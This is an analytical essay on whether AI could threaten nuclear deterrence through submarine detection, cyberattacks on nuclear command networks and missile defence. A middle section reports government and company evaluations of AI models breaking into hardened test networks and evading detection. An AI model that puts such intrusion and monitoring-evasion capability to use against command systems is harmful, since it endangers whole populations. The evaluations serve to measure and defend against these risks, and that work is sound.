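*Revealing Imaging Characteristics of Thermal Wakes from Underwater Vehicles Without Cooling-Water Discharge* (2026) describes a more promising pattern for AI to look for, the temperature changes that an underwater vehicle causes at the sea surface even if it releases no warm water. A single swirl in the wake looks like any other swirl in the sea, but the whole wake follows the vehicle's path, while wind shapes the background pattern. Software that examined the whole pattern might therefore find a wake that nobody could recognise from a small part. The wake was easier to detect at night. In calm weather a vehicle was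 harder to detect at depth, but in strong wind it could be harder to detect near the surface. A submarine's crew could use these findings to choose its depth, and cloud would hide the wake from satellites.

Lidar, which measures distance with pulses of laser light, doesn't depend on the submarine moving. Pimpale says that it can detect submarines within 200 m of the surface. A rough calculation suggests this is unrealistic for a satellite. If clear seawater removes 3% of the light in each metre, about five millionths of it survives the 400 m trip down and back. A pulse of five joules, which is close to the limit for eye safety, contains about 12 billion billion photons. If the hull reflected 5% of the light, a satellite 500 km up with a one-square-metre mirror would collect fewer than five photons. In coastal water that removed 10% per metre, it would collect none. Over clear water, an aircraft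 500 m up would collect about a million times as many photons as the satellite, so the 200 m figure is more believable for low-flying aircraft there, although Russia and China could shoot at them.

A lidar satellite would also search very slowly. Stefanick estimates that it would need about 2,000 pulses a second to hit a submarine three times in one pass, or about 2 kilowatts at one joule per pulse. If each pulse lit a spot 10 m wide, the satellite would cover about 250 km² an hour, and searching 3 million km² once would take more than a year of time over the water. Sweeping a strip 1 km wide would take about 200 kilowatts, while laser weapons start at around 10 kilowatts. Clouds cover 50–80% of the sky over the Taiwan Strait, depending on the season. Pimpale suggests that an attacker could wait for a clear day, but it would need clear skies over every submarine at once.

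Magnetic sensors can detect how a steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, but only within about 1 km. Some researchers claim that quantum sensors could extend this to 6 km. Because the distortion falls with the cube of the distance, six times the range requires a sensor 216 times as sensitive, and decoys would fool such a sensor more easily. Pimpale also hopes to detect neutrinos, particles that escape from a submarine's reactor through any shielding. The detector he uses to illustrate the difficulty contains about 50,000 tons of water, and he admits that the quantum effects that might make a smaller detector possible are speculative.

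Sanchez reaches similar conclusions about these sensors in *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*. (SSBN is the US Navy's abbreviation for a ballistic missile submarine.) He thinks that lidar and satellite sensors would need technical advances far beyond what seems plausible, and that quantum sensors don't address the problems that currently limit detection.

### Following a submarine after finding it

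A single detection is of little use if the attacker then loses the submarine. If the United States lost contact with a boat travelling at 10 km/h, a day later the boat could be anywhere in an area of about 181,000 km², roughly half the size of Germany. Pimpale estimates that a one-megaton nuclear depth charge would destroy a submarine within 2.25 miles (about 3.6 km). Eight such weapons might cover the possible area after an hour without contact, but covering it after a day would take about 4,400, more than the 3,700 warheads in the American stockpile.

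Stefanick calculates how long a search would take in conditions that favour the attacker. He assumes that five missile submarines hide in 3 million km² of water and that the United States sends ten attack submarines, which are built to hunt other vessels. Each missile submarine stays in its own region of 600,000 km², and two attack submarines search each region. The crews know the regions' boundaries, hear everything within 10 km, and meet no decoys or defences. Each pair searches 400 km² an hour and covers its region in 63 days.

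If the missile submarine moves, it may wander into water that the attackers have already searched. The chance of finding it within *t* days is then roughly

1 − e^(−*t*/63).

The search takes about six months to reach a 95% chance of finding any given boat, and the chance of finding all five in that time is lower. If AI doubled the distance at which the crews could hear a boat, the same search would still take three months.

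The United States could avoid searching for submarines at sea by waiting outside a port and following each one as it left. But passive sonar gives the direction of a sound, not its distance, so the follower has to manoeuvre to work out where its target is. It also has to stay quiet and be at least as fast as the target. American submarines could follow Soviet ones in the Cold War because they were much quieter, but Stefanick thinks they are very unlikely to regain that advantage over Russia or China.

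China's missile submarines are easier to track in peacetime, since China keeps only about one at sea. James Fanell, a retired American naval intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that the US Navy should follow every Chinese missile submarine from the start of its patrol. He said the boats were not loud enough to find with high certainty once a crisis began.

In an alert, the United States could run short of attack submarines to hunt Russian and Chinese submarines. It had 50 in 2022, compared with 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985. Sending ten against Russia and ten against China would use 40% of them, and in a war over Taiwan the navy would need the same submarines to attack Chinese ships.

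### Underwater drones

Drones might make up for the shortage of submarines. Baker (2024) warns in *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* that they could one day make American missile submarines vulnerable. Pimpale notes that drones are quicker to build than attack submarines and attract less attention. One of their main problems is avoiding nets and reefs and interpreting uncertain sounds without a human operator, and he expects AI to solve it.

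AI would help less with the drones' limited energy. Chinese researchers calculated that a large American drone with a hydrogen-oxygen power system could travel 560 km at 19 km/h, or about 2,780 km at 9.3 km/h. Even at the lower speed, it would run out of energy in about 12 days. Diesel engines would take it further but make more noise. A small nuclear reactor would need the same quieting equipment as a submarine's, which would make the drone bigger and more expensive.

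Several drones would therefore have to take turns following the submarine, and each would have to hand over wherever the submarine was. Stefanick assumes that a drone can signal to another one 10 km away. Following an American submarine across a patrol area of 10 million km² would then require about 100,000 drones waiting in a grid. The same spacing in 3 million km² of Russian or Chinese home waters would require about 30,000. A signalling range of 20 km would cut this to 7,500, but the submarine could hear the louder signals more easily. Software that predicted the submarine's course could reduce the number further, unless the crew varied its route.

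### Protected home waters

Cote (2019) argues that whether submarines are getting harder to hide depends on whose they are, who is hunting them and where. American missile submarines can reach tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean and rely mainly on being hard to find. Russia and China mostly keep theirs in bastions, the naval strategists' term for nearby seas that a country's aircraft, ships and attack submarines can defend. A bastion gives the hunter a smaller area to search but makes the search more dangerous.

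| | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|
| Noise of the main missile submarines | Borei class probably close to American submarines | Jin class noisier than Russia's in 2009; newer versions quieter, according to Chinese sources |
| Probable patrol areas | Barents and Kara Seas, Sea of Okhotsk | South China and Yellow Seas; perhaps parts of the East China Sea and Bohai Gulf |
| Approximate area | 3 million km² | 3 million km² |

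The evidence on noise is limited. In 2009, American naval intelligence rated China's Jin class as easier to detect than Russia's Akula attack submarines, and Russia's new Borei class as only slightly noisier than the Severodvinsk, also new. An American general said in 2021 that the Severodvinsk type was nearly as quiet as American submarines, and Stefanick infers from this that the Borei may be too. Russia's submarines are therefore probably quieter than China's, but the difference is hard to measure, and China is working to reduce it.

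Inside a bastion, the defender can hunt the hunter. Suppose the defender's sensors find an American attack submarine at an average rate *a*, and the attack submarine finds a missile submarine at an average rate *b*. The chance that the defender succeeds first is

*a* / (*a* + *b*).

If the defender installs enough sensors to make *a* three times *b*, that chance is 75%. A missile submarine can also deliberately lead a follower past friendly sensors, a tactic CIA analysts called "delousing".

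Russia and China are building the equipment for this. Russia has reportedly laid seabed sonar in the Arctic, and one of its design bureaus advertises a drone that can imitate a submarine and travel 1,400 km. China announced in 2017 that it would spend about $300 million over five years on an underwater surveillance network in the South and East China Seas. Both countries have large stocks of mines. A decoy can play a recording of a real submarine, and in shallow water the high frequencies that might reveal it as a recording fade before they reach a distant listener.

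Stefanick bases his 20-year forecast on these advantages. Russia and China can install, repair and connect sensors near their own coasts more cheaply than the United States can maintain them there. Their fixed sensors also continuously record local conditions, which provides good data for training AI. He expects progress in sensors and software to help Russia and China protect their submarines before it helps the United States find them.

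However, he also assumes that the United States and its rivals will improve at about the same pace. Pimpale objects that a large AI lead could put one side years ahead of the other in technology. This objection is fair for software, but a software lead would not remove the mines or let American drones recharge off the Russian coast.

### The Soviet submarines of the Cold War

In the late 1960s and the 1970s, the missiles on Soviet submarines had a short range, so many boats had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to get close enough to the United States. The US Navy laid microphones there that could pick up sound from hundreds of miles away, then sent aircraft and submarines to pinpoint each boat. By the 1980s, longer-range missiles allowed the Soviet Union to keep its submarines in defended waters near its own coast, known as bastions. The United States responded by towing microphones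 behind its vessels and tapping Soviet naval cables.

Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, later said of the Soviet missile submarines that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". Long and Green's history of this tracking is evidence that the public can be unaware of a window of vulnerability, a period in which a threat exists but the countermeasure does not.

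By 1972 the CIA believed that the Soviet navy knew about American proposals to follow its missile submarines and that it expected to meet Western submarines on the routes to the open sea. Even so, the Soviet navy may not have known how often its submarines were followed.

This history limits how much anyone can conclude from public evidence. Sanchez relied on unclassified results to judge what AI could do, and the Pentagon reviewed Stefanick's article before publication. If the United States had secretly found a better method, neither would be free to describe it. But the Cold War tracking depended on Soviet submarines being noisy, and Russian and Chinese submarines are getting quieter.

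### Predictions of a transparent ocean

Some researchers expect the oceans to become "transparent", meaning that submarines could no longer hide in them. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues (2020), in *Transparent Oceans?*, think this is likely by the 2050s and that submarine designers may be unable to prevent it. The engineer David Stupples predicts, according to Asia Times, that it could happen in the mid-2030s, as AI learns to predict where submarines will go. The Strategist's *Prospects for game-changers in submarine-detection technology* is more cautious, suggesting that digital technology may gradually make detection more reliable and that a few breakthroughs might change the balance.

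China's "Transparent Ocean" programme has attracted the most attention. Graham and Singer, in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, describe a five-layer network of sensors, from the seabed to space, that China is building to find American and allied submarines. Horowitz (2026) warns in testimony that public information about the programme is limited. Some Chinese articles claim that an AI system could cut an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5%. Two analysts quoted by Asia Times reply that this would require many connected layers of sensors and presumably a lot of data on how each target sounds. If the network works, it would make American attack submarines easier to find near China, which would help protect Chinese missile submarines.

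Predictions like these have been wrong before. Defense One (2020) reports that in 1993 American government auditors examined fears of a Soviet breakthrough in submarine detection. They called the claims unsubstantiated and said that people often used them to justify spending on other nuclear weapons.

Pimpale thinks AI could find most submarines, if not all, by combining data from sonar, wake detection, magnetic sensors, satellites and drones, rather than through any single breakthrough. But the sensors would share some weaknesses. Slow speed and depth hide a submarine from both sonar and wake radar, and ice blocks radar and lidar. Combining sensors helps much less if they all fail against the same submarine at the same time.

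The defender's response would depend on how much warning it got. Stefanick thinks a surveillance system covering a whole ocean would be impossible to hide, so rivals could prepare jammers and decoys before it was finished. Pimpale suggests that the United States could secretly add radar to new Starlink satellites, though he doubts it could keep the secret for long. He expects new submarines to take at least five to seven years to design and build, even with advanced AI, but allows only two to four years for the surveillance system. In the meantime, crews could slow down, dive deeper or move under the ice as soon as their navy suspected that someone was following them.

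## Whether AI-enabled cyber operations could block retaliation

Even when nobody can find a submarine, its crew normally waits for an order before firing. An attacker that couldn't destroy all of a rival's weapons might therefore try to stop or delay the order by hacking the rival's NC3 network. Pimpale thinks AI would help more directly with this than with any other way of slowing a rival's launch, because it is almost entirely software and intelligence work.

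### From detection to launch

To launch on warning, a state must complete several steps in order before the attacking warheads land. The table condenses Pimpale's list. His figures for assessment and decision are guesses.

| Step | What has to happen | What a delay might be worth to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Satellites detect the heat of the launch, and radars later track the warheads | About 15 minutes, if the satellites fail and only the radars work |
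| Assessment | Officers judge whether the attack is real and who launched it | A few minutes, while leaders wait for better data |
| Decision | Leaders choose a response | About 10 minutes, if the leaders are dead and someone else has to take over |
| Order | Commanders send launch codes to the crews | Little for silos with several buried cables; perhaps hours for submarines |
| Execution | Crews fire, and the missiles fly clear of the area under attack | Unknown, because the attacker would have to interfere with each crew's equipment |

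An attacker could leave leaders no spare time to order retaliation by disabling their early-warning satellites, or just by making leaders distrust them. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. If satellites detected the launch at once, leaders who needed 15 minutes to understand the warning and order a reply would have up to 15 minutes to spare. Radar gives less time because it can't see a warhead below the horizon. The first American warning radars, from 1961, gave about 15 minutes' notice. If leaders waited for such a radar to confirm the attack and then took 15 minutes to respond, the warheads would arrive just as they finished.

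Submarine missiles fired from near the coast would reach their targets in about 10 minutes, or less than five if the targets were coastal, so leaders who needed 15 minutes to decide would be too late even if every sensor and radio worked. The attacker would then need a cyberattack only in case leaders decided faster than expected.

But the United States probably couldn't destroy every target in the first 10 minutes. According to Pimpale's summary, Lieber and Press's 2006 plan for a strike on Russia used 2,890 warheads, far more than the 1,770 the United States now deploys, though more accurate weapons would reduce the number needed. Their plan used land-based missiles to follow up the first attack. If the United States launched all its missiles at once, the land-based ones would arrive about 20 minutes after the first submarine missiles. Russian crews whose silos survived the first wave could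 fire during those 20 minutes, so blocking their orders would be most useful then.

Delaying the warning of an attack would achieve less if the defender already planned to wait for a nuclear explosion before retaliating. An American official said in 1997 that the United States would confirm nuclear explosions before retaliating, and Pimpale suspects that Russia and China would probably wait for at least one too. False alarms give them a good reason to wait. In an incident Pimpale dates to 1980, President Carter's national security adviser got a call in the middle of the night reporting hundreds of incoming missiles. A minute before the adviser planned to phone Carter, he learned in a second call that the alarm was false.

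### Which weapons can afford to wait

Delaying retaliation by 20 minutes could give an attacker enough time to destroy a silo, because the attacker already knows where it is. The delay is much less useful against a missile truck that has left its garrison, because the truck has more time to get away unless the attacker is already tracking it.

A short delay in retaliation would barely help an attacker against submarines. Even under Stefanick's assumptions, which favour the attacker, an extra day of searching would give it only about a 1.6% chance of finding any given submarine.

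Submarines are the easiest nuclear weapons to cut off from launch orders. Only very low radio frequencies reach them under water, and the transmitters on land are large, fixed targets. The United States can also transmit from aircraft that trail long antennas, but these radiate about 200 kilowatts, compared with 1.8 megawatts from a land station, so an enemy could jam their signals. Pimpale concludes that an attacker could probably delay retaliation by submarines, and by mobile launchers too if it destroyed their communications satellites. He thinks silos would be much harder to cut off, because burying extra cables is cheap. But he knows of no country that has buried a deep cable network solely for nuclear orders, so some silos may be easier to cut off today than they need to be.

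An attacker can most easily cut off communications with the weapons that are least harmed by a delay. Silo missiles might be destroyed within 20 minutes, but their crews are the hardest to cut off.

### What AI models could do in 2026

AI models got much better at hacking in 2026. In April the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, announced that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates the attack would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps.

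AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. It also gives AISI's February estimate that the length of cyber task a model could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, or increasing roughly sixfold in a year. Both models then exceeded this trend, though AISI couldn't tell whether this was a new, faster trend or a single jump.

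On September 1, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model qualifies if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

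The security company Irregular tested Astra in cooperation with OpenAI and found clearer limits. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved none of the challenges in the hardest group and did not successfully attack any fully hardened target.

In December, AISI reported a harder test using a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which had strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. Help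 Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

This test provides some of the best evidence that an AI lead could matter for nuclear command, because models went from failing it every time to succeeding every time in one generation. A country with a seven-month lead, which is Pimpale's estimate of the American lead over China, might temporarily be able to break into networks that its rival had judged safe after testing them with its own models.

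### From a test network to a nuclear one

The test networks were easier targets than a nuclear command network would be. On The Last Ones, AISI started the models inside the network, with no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team. AISI had also switched off one of the usual Windows defences for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

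AISI still calls the Zero Energy result "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models behaved in ways it had not seen before and may be able to do more. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the network's design, is more cautious. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or that it could evade a capable security team.

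AI has also helped attackers outside the laboratory. The Jakarta Post reports separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. But those organisations depend on the internet, while many nuclear command systems have no connection to it, and some don't use digital technology at all. An AI model can search a copy of a web browser for flaws without a time limit, but before one could search Russian launch software, American agencies would have to steal a copy or reach a machine that runs it.

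An attacker would also have to block many systems. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that the American NC3 network consists of more than 150 systems, and Winter-Levy expects nuclear states to use separate networks with different software and radio frequencies. This redundancy protects a state only if the systems really differ. Suppose a missile base can receive orders over three separate links, and an attacker has a 90% chance of blocking each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has about a 73% chance of silencing the base, and only about a 4% chance of silencing ten such bases. But if every link at every base shared one flaw, and the attacker had a 90% chance of exploiting it, the chance of silencing all ten would be 90%.

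### Lin's warning about nuclear systems

Herbert Lin, a cybersecurity scholar at Stanford University, thinks nuclear systems have more cyber weaknesses than their isolation and age suggest. In *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (2021), he examined the whole American nuclear enterprise and argued that anything digital in it can be hacked. He expects modernisation to increase the risk because new functions make software more complex and therefore more prone to flaws, and because systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces give an attacker more ways in. He also argues that even a false claim by an enemy to have planted malware might make leaders who believed it lose confidence in their own weapons.

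Other evidence supports him. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, reached machines that had no internet connection. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that command networks have blurred edges. He points out that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and that a "staggering number" of ordinary military networks feed into them or could do so. He says the boundary is even less clear in some other nuclear states. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) says the United States may also use commercial systems in its future network.

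Lin wrote mainly about American systems, and outsiders know much less about Russia's and China's. For the reasons he gives, their networks very likely contain flaws too. But an attacker would need to know about enough of these flaws in advance, and those flaws would all have to still exist on the day of the strike.

### Staying hidden until the strike

American hackers would have to get into a rival's command network well before a strike and keep their access secret, because GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took about 30 times as long as an intercontinental missile's flight. A rival with a 2% chance of discovering them in any month would have about a 52% chance of discovering them within three years.

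Hiding is also the skill in which Irregular measured the least progress. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 52% of its evasion tests and GPT-5.6 Sol in 51%, although Astra was much better at finding and exploiting flaws. The set of tests was small. Some defenders are also easy to evade. When AISI released AI agents into a copy of its own systems, one basic commercial alarm system flagged none of their activity. A nuclear command network presumably has better monitoring, but nobody outside the government that runs it can check.

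A rival that found the intruders might quietly shut them out, or it might conclude that a nuclear attack was coming. Russia's published policy lists interference with its nuclear response among the conditions for using nuclear weapons. An accidental failure can also look like an attack. In 1967 a solar flare disabled United States warning radars, and for a time American leaders thought the Soviet Union was jamming them. Officers who had spent years worrying about American AI might be quicker to blame the United States for a computer failure.

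American hackers would have to practise on a replica of a secret Russian network, and Zero Energy shows how hard it is to get a replica right. AISI built its own network with help from a security company and still left in a router setting that changed the result. An American replica of the Russian network would contain more mistakes, and some could make the attack look easier than it was.

AI would also help the defender. When AISI used several recent models to search its own systems for weaknesses, every model found something worth fixing. Experts discussed uses of AI in nuclear systems at a Federation of American Scientists roundtable in February 2026, and the organisation listed searching for cyber flaws among the less risky ones. A defender can give its models the full source code and let them search openly, while an attacker usually has to work in secret with partial knowledge.

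This argument is weaker if the attacker has a large AI lead, because the older, freely available models that Russia would use in Pimpale's scenario might miss flaws that an American model would find. Russia would also have to fix the flaws it did find. The National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to fix weaknesses within hours, but a government can hardly rewrite launch software that quickly without risking a new fault. A lagging state's best protection may be to rely less on software, for example by keeping a simple radio or telephone line that works without it.

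### If the order never comes

Some states have prepared for the possibility that their leaders can't order retaliation. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, which is reportedly still in use. Winter-Levy describes it as designed to trigger retaliation automatically, but published accounts include a human decision. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports that someone first had to switch the system on. It then monitored radiation, ground tremors and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost its communications link to the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker.

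The officer could then decide whether to fire. A retired Soviet general said in an interview that planners had briefly considered a fully automatic system but thought it too likely to start a nuclear war by accident.

Perimeter makes a cyberattack on Moscow's communications less attractive. If American warheads were exploding in Russia and the link to the leadership had gone dead, both conditions for giving the officer launch authority would be met. Pimpale guesses that this transfer would take 5–15 minutes, a delay that would still help an attacker racing to destroy silos. The officer would also need a way to reach the missile crews, which the backup transmitters at Yurya may provide by sending launch codes from a missile in flight.

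An attacker could also try to destroy Perimeter's bunker, which is said to be about 300 m under a mountain called Kosvinsky Kamen. AI-enabled hacking would not help a weapon get through the rock. Pimpale thinks an earth-penetrating nuclear weapon that the United States designed and then cancelled might have reached the bunker. But existing designs for such weapons need a bomber to carry them, and it would have to fly deep into Russia without raising the alarm.

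Britain has a much simpler fallback, a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister carried on each of its missile submarines. If the commander judges that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country, he opens the letter, which may tell him to retaliate. The contents are secret, so an enemy can't know what he would do. Hackers can't alter a sealed letter in a safe, and cutting the submarine off from London would give the commander one more reason to consider opening it.

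Little is publicly known about what a Russian or Chinese submarine crew would do without orders. Pimpale thinks submarines probably have some procedure for retaliating if they lose contact and can confirm that a nuclear war has begun, though it may take time. This is less certain for China, which has disclosed no system for passing on launch authority. That fits the priority on political control that Wu describes. Requiring an order from the top for every launch reduces the risk from accidents and rogue officers, but makes it easier for an enemy to prevent retaliation by blocking the order.

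Because China keeps most of its warheads in storage, units that survived a surprise attack might need orders to collect warheads, load them and move, as well as an order to fire. A cyberattack that disrupted this process for several days could harm China far more than a 20-minute delay would harm Russia. China is reducing this weakness as it builds its warning system and puts more forces on alert.

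To disarm a state with a cyberattack alone, the attacker would have to disable the weapons permanently, or keep every crew from firing until it had found and destroyed them all. Nothing in the 2026 tests comes close to either. A more plausible aim is to confuse early warning or delay the launch order for 10 or 20 minutes while missiles destroy the silos and any missile trucks still in their garrisons. Russia's submarines at sea could still retaliate hours or days later. A short delay could matter much more against China, which normally has only about one submarine at sea, because the attacker might have only a dozen missiles left to stop.

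## Missile defence and how many warheads would get through

If a first strike left China with a dozen missiles, the United States would have to shoot them down or risk losing a dozen cities. One warhead over a major American city could kill a million people, according to *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), an American Physical Society study co-chaired by the physicist Laura Grego. She and her colleagues conclude that a defence against nuclear missiles gives decisive protection only when it is nearly perfect.

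### Three chances to hit a missile

A long-range missile is hard to intercept in each of its three phases of flight. In the boost phase, which lasts three to five minutes, the engines burn brightly and the warheads are still attached. But the rival usually launches from deep inside its own territory, so an interceptor has to be close by already. In the midcourse phase, the warheads coast through space for 20–30 minutes. The terminal phase begins when they re-enter the atmosphere and lasts less than a minute, so each battery of interceptors can protect only a small area.

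The midcourse phase gives a defence the most time, but it is also where decoys work best. Space has no air to slow light objects, so a metal-coated balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The rival can also put the warhead inside a balloon so that it looks like the decoys. American interceptors carry a "kill vehicle", a small craft that steers itself into the target. Its sensor detects the objects only as points of light until the last few seconds before impact.

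AI could compare the flicker of those points with radar data faster than older software, but it couldn't recover details that no sensor had recorded. Pimpale suggests hitting each object with a laser pulse. The pulse would vaporise a thin layer of the surface, and the recoil would push a light balloon off course while barely moving a warhead. This is a better idea than relying on software alone, because a decoy would have to be as heavy as a warhead to pass the test, and would then take up a warhead's place on the missile. But the United States would have to build the lasers and then hit every real warhead.

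A rival can also saturate the defence by sending more objects than it can engage, or blind its radars. A one-megaton explosion 400 km up would create a cloud of charged gas more than 400 km across, and the main American tracking radars couldn't follow anything behind it. A submarine crew with 16 missiles could use one to hide the other 15 from the radars.

### The 44 interceptors

The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors against long-range missiles, 40 in Alaska and four in California. The interceptors hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests (55%) between 1999 and the 2025 study. The test conditions were easy. Only two targets had the range of an intercontinental missile, and the test planners knew in advance how any decoys would differ from the warhead. The Pentagon plans to add 21 newer interceptors from about 2028, at more than half a billion dollars each, including development.

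Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022) reported that the Missile Defense Agency, which runs the system, disputed the first edition of the American Physical Society's study. The Pentagon's testing office says the complete system has shown it can stop a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. The Society accepts that the system may have some ability against such an attack, but not against one with good decoys.

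If each interceptor has a 55% chance of a hit and the chances are independent, firing four at one warhead gives a 96% chance of destroying it:

1 − 0.45⁴ ≈ 0.96.

If four interceptors are fired at each warhead, 44 interceptors are enough to engage 11 warheads. The chance of stopping all 11 is only about 63%. If each warhead came with nine convincing decoys, the 44 interceptors would be enough for only one warhead and its decoys.

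The US Navy also has interceptors on its ships. In November 2020 one of them destroyed a target with the range of an intercontinental missile, though under highly favourable conditions. The navy could eventually carry hundreds of these interceptors, more than the number of Chinese missiles likely to survive an American first strike. The ship-based interceptors are as easy to fool with decoys as the ground-based ones, but China can't be certain that its decoys would work.

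### Golden Dome in 2026

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger defence, now called Golden Dome, to protect the country from every kind of missile attack, including one by Russia or China. According to El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*, General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, wants the first phase to deter a strike on American leaders or a limited attack by a state such as North Korea. He plans to do this by 2028, mostly with equipment the Pentagon already owns. A second phase, due in 2035, would add technology that isn't ready yet.

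Guetlein estimates the cost at $185 billion through 2035, and Congress had provided about $22.9 billion by April 2026. The Congressional Budget Office estimates it at $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The estimates differ partly because they cover different things. The government hasn't published a design, so the office priced one that could do roughly what Trump's order requires.

Interceptors in orbit would account for about 60% of Golden Dome's estimated $1.2 trillion cost. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* describes 7,800 satellites at $22 million each, with nearly 1,600 replaced every year because each lasts only five years. They could engage only ten missiles at once, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*, and a single Russian Borei submarine carries 16.

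The orbital interceptors may never be deployed. In April the US Space Force hired 12 companies to develop prototypes. Adevărul's *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump*, a Romanian article based on Bloomberg's reporting, says the Pentagon has since dropped SpaceX and two others from the group writing the control software, and Firefly Aerospace and Booz Allen Hamilton from the group working on launching interceptors from satellites. Lockheed Martin and Anduril are among those still competing. Guetlein has said he won't go ahead with these weapons if they cost too much, and the Democrats, who are due to take control of Congress in January 2027, doubt that the country needs them.

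### Why interceptors in orbit have to be so numerous

An interceptor in low orbit is usually on the wrong side of the Earth when a missile takes off. Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, calculate how many satellites it takes to have enough of them within reach. If an interceptor flies at speed *v* and has *t* seconds before the missile's engines stop, it can reach a target up to *vt* away. The time *t* is the missile's burn time minus the time the defence needs to detect the launch and decide to fire. The number of satellites is then roughly

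*n* × 4*R*² sin *L* / (*vt* + *r*)²,

where *n* is the number of missiles launched together, *R* is the Earth's radius, *L* is the latitude of the northernmost launch site and *r* is the radius of the launch area. The formula divides the part of the Earth that the satellites fly over by the area one interceptor can cover, then multiplies by the number of missiles.

The table gives their results for a defence that takes 30 seconds to decide and uses interceptors that fly at 4 km/s, the speed they consider most feasible.

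| Missiles to stop | Burn time | Satellites needed | Cost to build and launch | Yearly replacement cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 North Korean mobile missiles of a hypothetical fast type | 100 seconds | 5,646 | $24 billion | $4.9 billion |
| 110 missiles in China's densest silo field | 190 seconds | 27,319 | $118 billion | $24 billion |
| 34 Russian Sarmat heavy missiles | 245 seconds, plus 100 to release warheads | 2,646 | $11 billion | $2.3 billion |

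These figures assume one interceptor per missile, no spares, and a cost of only $1.3 million per interceptor, a price that Lair and colleagues call unlikely. The cost in the Sarmat row looks low because it assumes the missile can be intercepted at any point until it releases its last warhead, by which time it may already have released most of the others.

AI could help most directly by shortening the time taken to decide whether to fire. Cutting it from 45 seconds to 15 would reduce the number of satellites needed against the Chinese silo field by about 30%, and against the fast North Korean missiles by more than half. But a system that fires within 15 seconds leaves a person no real time to object, and it might attack a peaceful space launch.

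Faster interceptors would also reduce the number of satellites needed, but they require much more fuel. By the same calculation, a satellite weighs 715 kg with a 4 km/s interceptor and 5,420 kg with an 8 km/s one. Better software can save some weight in electronics, but most of the weight is the rocket. In *Golden Dome's Space-Based Missile Defense Has a Physics Problem*, defensehub reports that the physicist David Wright found that 240 kg satellites would leave more than 75% of the sky at middle latitudes uncovered. Wright thinks partial coverage is worthless in practice, because an adversary could predict the gaps and fire through them.

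### What AI could make cheaper

Pimpale wants about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, mainly to deal with a missed submarine. He assumes that each one weighs a tonne, that launch costs $100 per kilogram, and that AI and mass production cut the price of an interceptor to about $100,000. Building and launching them all would then cost $20 billion. Replacing a fifth of them each year would add $4 billion a year, bringing the total to about $100 billion over 20 years, which the United States could easily afford.

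Pimpale probably assumes too many satellites and much too low a price. He allows 10,000 satellites for each missile in a salvo, while the Congressional Budget Office's design needs only 780. At that rate, providing two interceptors for each of a Borei's 16 missiles would take about 25,000 satellites, which would cost about $550 billion at $22 million each. If AI made them ten times cheaper, they would cost $55 billion, plus $11 billion a year for replacements. A defence against one submarine is therefore conceivable with the tenfold saving that Pimpale forecasts, but his $20 billion figure requires a saving of more than a hundredfold.

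AI could plausibly cut the cost of design, control software, simulation and paperwork, but these make up a smaller share of the price when the Pentagon buys 25,000 satellites rather than a few dozen. Analysts quoted in *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (Albon, 2025) expected the interceptors to cost more than launching them into orbit, which supports Pimpale's case. But Pimpale accepts that the interceptors' chips and optics would stay expensive, and that factories depend on unwritten know-how.

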